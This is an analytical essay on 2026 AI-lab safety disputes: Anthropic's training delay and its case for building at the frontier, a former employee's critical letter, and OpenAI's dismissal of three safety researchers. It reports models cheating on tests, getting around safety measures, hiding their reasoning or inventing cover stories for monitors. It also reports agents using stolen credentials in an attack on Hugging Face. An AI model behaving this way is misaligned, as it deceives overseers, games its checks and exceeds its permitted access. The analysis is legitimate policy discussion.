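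That autumn, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei revealed the delay in a second essay on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and said that no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

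The six-week delay was more than Anthropic's weakened policy on pausing required. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But six weeks is at most about an eighth of the one or two years that Amodei had said could make a large difference. The effect is also small if Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, as METR had estimated. At that rate, even with a complete stop for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

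In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved closer to Coxon on who should decide. He proposed a law that would include compulsory testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still thought pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, it would bring great benefits, and he believed people could build it safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote.

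That belief doesn't contradict Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, since the problem could be solvable even if no one has solved it yet. But Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind. Without a test agreed beforehand, staff could keep failing to find a method while their leaders remained confident that one existed.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI, wanted something much closer to Coxon's proposal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland argued, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. The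 group thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, while Amodei was hoping for a year or two. If the group is right about how long alignment will take, American companies could follow Amodei's plan and still not have enough time.

### The argument for building at the frontier

Amodei's second essay also gives his fullest explanation of why a company that fears AI should build it. He argues that several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so Anthropic can't prevent it by refusing to take part, and that the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and guard their models. A careful company can make its own models safer and, by publishing its methods and competing for staff, start the "race to the top" that he had described to Nathan Calvin. Amodei still thought this worked better for the leading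 company.

As an example of how the pressure works, he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he said, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

OpenAI's behaviour that autumn partly fits this account. Anthropic promised in September to let in embedded evaluators, and by November OpenAI was describing the first phase of its own embedded assessments. But the White House had also recommended similar steps to the whole industry, and OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face. It's hard to say how much Anthropic's example contributed to the change.

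Coxon had said Anthropic believed it must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei rejected this, writing that his "Race to the Top" did not mean building safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. But Marks, who works for him, named fear of less responsible competitors as a reason companies keep building. Anthropic's staff may have several reasons for continuing to build, and these differ in whether the company must finish first to succeed or can set an example from near the front.

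Amodei admitted that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He conceded in a footnote that the company could still influence others from behind, though less powerfully. That concession weakens the case for leading, because the benefit of being first is then only how much more influence a leader has than a close second. It is also in tension with the remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which Calvin had criticised a month earlier.

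Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic makes its competitors race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thought even the best available practices were badly inadequate, so improving them did not justify the race to superintelligence. The objection depends on how hard alignment is. Better practices across the industry could save a great many lives if careful engineering can make AI safe, but they may do little more than make the race look respectable if safety requires a discovery that nobody is close to making.

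Anthropic's competitors could make the same argument. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each consider their own company the most responsible. Each company would then have a reason to stay ahead of the others, but at most one of them could be right. A company could reasonably trust its own judgement if outsiders agreed with it, and embedded evaluators could also provide that outside view.

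An employee who accepts all of Anthropic's reasoning still has to decide whether to work there, and the answer depends partly on the job. Hubinger's research needs access to the most capable models, and if he left, the company would probably build them anyway with weaker alignment work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that he was joining to help design Claude's character, which might also make a model safer. Coxon's job was to help make models more capable, so he and Hubinger could agree about everything in the thread and both be right to choose differently.

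A good safety researcher who stays also helps the company by attracting recruits, reassuring customers, and making it easier for everyone else there to feel that someone is dealing with the problem. Hubinger reduced that reassurance when he said publicly that there was no plan.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh, a later critic, had worked at Anthropic for much longer than Coxon. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that about three months after leaving, and after hundreds of conversations outside the company, it had become hard to justify Anthropic's net effect on the world.

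Zarkesh did not accuse Anthropic's staff of bad faith, and wrote that Amodei was driven by an immense care for the world. Zarkesh was worried by their good opinion of themselves, because people who think their company is more likely than others to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and can more easily justify compromising on safety. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to risk falling behind.

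According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. The company's withdrawn commitment to pause was one example of safety policies giving way to competition.

Zarkesh also described a motive for Anthropic's staff to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by its distrust of them, so anyone who starts to think better of OpenAI has to wonder whether their own work is making the world worse. Zarkesh found this deeply unsettling, and admitted to not seeing the full extent of this motivated reasoning until after leaving.

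Coxon had noticed something similar, and told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pushing ahead. But Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI for most of three years, also thought its staff had failed to grasp what was at stake. His testimony therefore supports part of Anthropic's low opinion of OpenAI, even though he objected to how Anthropic acted on it.

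The companies' public positions had moved closer together by November. Chief executives of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's posts, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI then published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and roughly indicate how capable its pretraining has made it. Pachocki proposed using such figures to set industry-wide limits.

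Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had given up some of its most closely guarded information without any promise that others would do the same. Zarkesh also saw that a limit based on perplexity might favour OpenAI, and that perplexity is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do. Almost any other limit would have faults too, so Anthropic could always find a good objection, and its staff might be unable to tell whether they were raising it for safety or to keep their lead.

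The letter's weakest part is its account of Anthropic's effect on others. Zarkesh wrote that the company had sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by helping China through distillation (training one model on another's output), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. These effects are plausible, and Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but neither of them measured how much Anthropic did so. Internal plans showing that OpenAI or Google brought a model forward because of Claude would support Zarkesh. The charge would be much weaker if the two companies already had the same schedule before Anthropic released anything comparable.

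Zarkesh also credited Anthropic for its alignment research and embedded evaluators, and for delaying pretraining and moving researchers to safety. The delay in particular is evidence against the idea that Anthropic would never risk its position. Anthropic does not seem to have answered the letter publicly. Amodei's second essay was not written as a reply, but his admission in it that leading speeds up the field concerns the same problem.

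### Staff doubts about the strongest internal models

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. An Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

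The sources gave two technical reasons for their worry. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model also gets better at cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Second, the most advanced models were showing less of their written reasoning, or inventing a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

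Some employees thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. People who knew about the models feared that executives would put profit first.

Anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies. But neither company, in its reported answer, denied that the models were hard to control.

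An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This addresses the fear that OpenAI would rush to release a dangerous model, but not the objection of employees who thought the company should stop training such models, or the risk from models its own staff already use.

Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson also said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", citing the delay to pretraining as an example. This wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, though the company had already slowed down once.

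Amodei's case for staying at the frontier relies on recruits, customers and journalists to reward careful developers. If companies keep their best models internal, these groups can't judge precautions they never see. Evaluators working inside a company might see those precautions, and could inform outsiders if the company let them report what they find.

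## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. Leike, Brundage and Coxon had resigned, so whether they had broken company rules was not at issue. Here the two sides disagree about what the researchers did and why OpenAI dismissed them, as well as about safety. Whether the researchers broke a rule or were treated unfairly doesn't settle whether they were right about the risks or whether OpenAI kept its safety promises.

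### From the Hugging Face attack to the letter

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) traces the dispute to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and OpenAI let both examine its internal records of the attack. Their report, published in late August, helped to show how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) noted that the two groups called their investigation "brief".

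Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, as Anthropic had just done.

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the newspaper later added their names, citing anonymous sources. The three say they did not give the story to the press.

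They published their open letter on 8 October. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI had sent the company a memo about the dismissals the day before. The leader agreed in the memo with the letter's recommendations, so OpenAI had presumably received the letter before publication. OpenAI gave the memo to NPR and posted a statement on X on 9 October.

### Three people and three explanations

| Person | Job | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | Response |
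|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Research on monitoring models' written reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | Alignment tests, and work with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
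| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team, who helped lead work on safety cases | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by accident |

The reasons in the table come from the researchers themselves. OpenAI has not publicly given a separate reason for each dismissal.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak said nobody told him which message or conversation was the problem, and that OpenAI gave him nothing in writing.

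His complaint and OpenAI's could both be accurate. If METR asked for a document that OpenAI's lawyers wanted to withhold, and Korbak sent it, the company could truthfully say that he had mishandled sensitive information, even though he was helping with an investigation it had asked for. Nobody has reported that this happened, but the possibility shows why the exact rules matter.

OpenAI says its policies were "clear". Korbak and colleagues wrote that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its internal policies for it "in real time". A dated copy of the rules for sharing information with METR would do much to resolve this disagreement. In their letter, the three flatly deny one leak to the press but are more careful about outside contacts, saying only that they don't believe they went beyond the mandates of their jobs and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow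 the policies.

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree on commitments to keep their models easy to monitor, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Those executives could confirm or deny this. The letter says he understood senior people to be "supportive", but they may not have approved every document he sent.

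Balesni wrote that in his exit call, OpenAI implied he had leaked its intellectual property. He invited the company to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. "I expect they will not, because our firing was pretextual," he added.

Wang says her case had nothing to do with METR. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and she could not log out of the account herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whose they were. She says that when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

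Her account is the easiest of the three to check, because OpenAI should have her requests to IT, her message to the executive and a log of which emails she opened. If she opened one email and reported it straight away, dismissing her was very harsh. If the log showed she had opened many over several weeks, her explanation would look much weaker.

Wang's case also fits poorly with the first news reports, which said all three had shared secrets with an outside group. It doesn't fit her own warning well either. She wrote that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She had been prominent in the argument over slowing down and had coined the term "pacing", which the July petition made popular. But hundreds of her colleagues signed that petition, and the letter does not connect her dismissal to any particular concern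 she had raised.

### What OpenAI denied and what it left out

OpenAI's first statement accused the three of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. That wording could cover both Wang's inbox and the contacts with outside groups. A week later the company said it had acted after a "thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan reported that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

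When reporters asked for more detail, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. These statements leave it unclear whether any one researcher committed several violations, because the company may have been counting violations across all three.

OpenAI also told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that some of it involved that work, which would support Korbak's account of what he was told. But OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack in its comments to Fortune. The company may have considered the contact with METR one of several violations, but not the decisive one.

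In these statements OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, who had received it or whether any harm had followed. Employers often keep such details private, and OpenAI may have been protecting itself from a lawsuit or the three from further embarrassment. Neither reason would have stopped it from telling each of them privately, in writing, what they had done wrong, which a thorough investigation would normally have documented.

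METR could say what Korbak told it, but declined to comment. Its silence is weak evidence for either side because METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to keep working inside the company. The three researchers did not respond to NPR's interview requests, so reporters had little chance to question them about the gaps in their accounts.

The three also tried to answer rumours in their letter. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which raised concerns that the model might be harder to monitor. The three say that none of them was the source and that they do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their work on getting companies to limit such designs. That is plausible, since rivals may be less willing to negotiate once a confidential subject is in the news. But someone worried about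 a design might also want the public to know about it, so the argument is weak evidence that none of them was the source.

In the statements reporters quoted, OpenAI did not accuse them of that leak. The letter also mentions allegations about a shared "board-level memo", which the three say nobody at OpenAI had raised with them. If so, they could not have answered those allegations before they lost their jobs.

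Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. She may have been thinking of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose dismissal in 2024 led to a similar argument over whether he had leaked. The two cases look alike partly because OpenAI has published little about either.

Two of the three had helped outsiders investigate the company's worst known failure, which does look suspicious. Balesni thinks they lost their jobs for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". But the people who worked on that investigation handled unusually sensitive information and talked to outsiders constantly, so they had more chances than most employees to break a rule. OpenAI's treatment of other staff would be better evidence of its motive. For example, the researchers would have much stronger grounds for suspicion if a salesperson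 had told a supplier too much that year and received only a warning.

### What became of the three requests

The letter ends with three requests: that OpenAI keep its promise to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its researchers talk openly with each other and with outside safety groups. The authors feared in particular that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access.

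OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. The memo's author wrote that the company agreed "strongly".

The researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true. Later in October, METR published a report on OpenAI's internal monitoring. In November, METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped found in 2023, were among OpenAI's first embedded evaluators. It is harder to tell whether these groups have all the access Altman promised. OpenAI could keep every evaluator and still make the arrangement less useful by routing their questions through lawyers, so a fair comparison would look at what METR could see and whom it could talk to before and after the dismissals.

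Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which works only as long as a model does its important thinking in words that people can read. The letter quotes Pachocki, who has called the ability to monitor models this way "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The three researchers asked OpenAI and its competitors not to go ahead with any development that weakens this ability further while they depend on it for safety.

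If OpenAI agreed to that, it would have to reject a more capable design whenever the design made the model's reasoning harder to read. It may only have meant that it considers monitoring important, which wouldn't require it to reject anything. The employees who spoke to Axios in November said the most advanced models were showing less of their written reasoning. That is the trend the three had warned about, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, because training can have this effect without anyone intending it. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, OpenAI lost two researchers who had been working on the problem.

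The letter's third request is for OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI could meet much of this request with a few pages of instructions. The memo's promise that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" is welcome, but it addresses a broader worry. An employee deciding whether to send METR a spreadsheet needs a more detailed rule.

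### Whether the dismissals discouraged dissent

The three researchers said their dismissals, and the way OpenAI talked about them, had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" intended to discredit the three. They no longer worked there, so they were relying partly on what friends told them. They also had an interest in making the claim, since it shifted the dispute from their own conduct to everybody's safety.

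Still, the effect they describe would not require bad motives on OpenAI's part, since even a justified dismissal can frighten people who don't know the reason for it. An employee who hears that a colleague lost a job for sending a particular secret document can avoid sending secret documents, but one who hears only that the colleague mishandled information while working with METR may stop talking to METR.

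This matters most for the outside evaluators, who can read records on their own but often need someone to explain them or point out that an important log is missing. Korbak's successor might reasonably ask a manager to approve every answer to evaluators, because California's whistleblower law would not protect staff who made a mistake.

The research leader took the other side in a memo, which is the clearest statement from somebody still at OpenAI. The leader presumably knew more about the investigation than most staff did. But this was a manager defending a decision the company had already made, and OpenAI passed the memo to reporters, so it is better evidence of the official position than of how ordinary researchers felt.

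The memo's claim that OpenAI does not punish people for raising concerns has some support. Hundreds of employees had signed the July petition, and Pachocki had publicly supported slowing down. If OpenAI routinely dismissed people for such opinions, it would have lost a large part of its staff. But people who help an outside investigator use confidential information every day, which signing a petition does not require. Staff could therefore feel free to say that AI is dangerous but be afraid to share their evidence with an evaluator.

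Seven weeks after the first reports of the dismissals, OpenAI employees were still arguing about the strongest internal models, and some described the debates to Axios anonymously. Their anonymity could be a sign of fear, but people who talked to reporters about OpenAI in 2024 usually withheld their names too.

Anonymous surveys of staff, with the same questions before and after the dismissals, would be much better evidence. OpenAI could also count how many employees approached the embedded evaluators without a manager asking them to. A drop in the survey scores or in that count would support the three researchers, though OpenAI would have to rule out the possibility that staff had less to complain about.

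### How fear would distort later statements of support

If staff did become more afraid, anything good they said about OpenAI afterwards would be harder to interpret. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers, half of whom think it is doing well and half of whom are worried. One year, 20 from each group give their opinion in public, and an outsider correctly concludes that the staff are divided. The company then dismisses some researchers without explaining why. The next year, 20 contented researchers speak publicly, but only 4 worried ones do. The outsider now hears five favourable opinions for every critical one, although nobody has changed their mind and everybody who spoke was sincere.

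The problem gets worse if some of the worried researchers praise the company to look loyal. An outsider then has to doubt each favourable statement as well as the overall balance of opinion. This is unfair to employees who sincerely think OpenAI handles safety well, because they can't easily prove they would have felt free to say the opposite. The company's old exit agreements raised the same kind of doubt about the silence of former employees.

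Some support would still be convincing. An employee who defends one of OpenAI's decisions but openly criticises another has shown that they are willing to disagree with the company. A statement that outsiders can check, such as how many documents METR requested and how many it received, is useful no matter what the speaker fears. The most helpful defence of the dismissals would come from someone who had signed the July petition, read the whole investigation file and was free to publish either conclusion.
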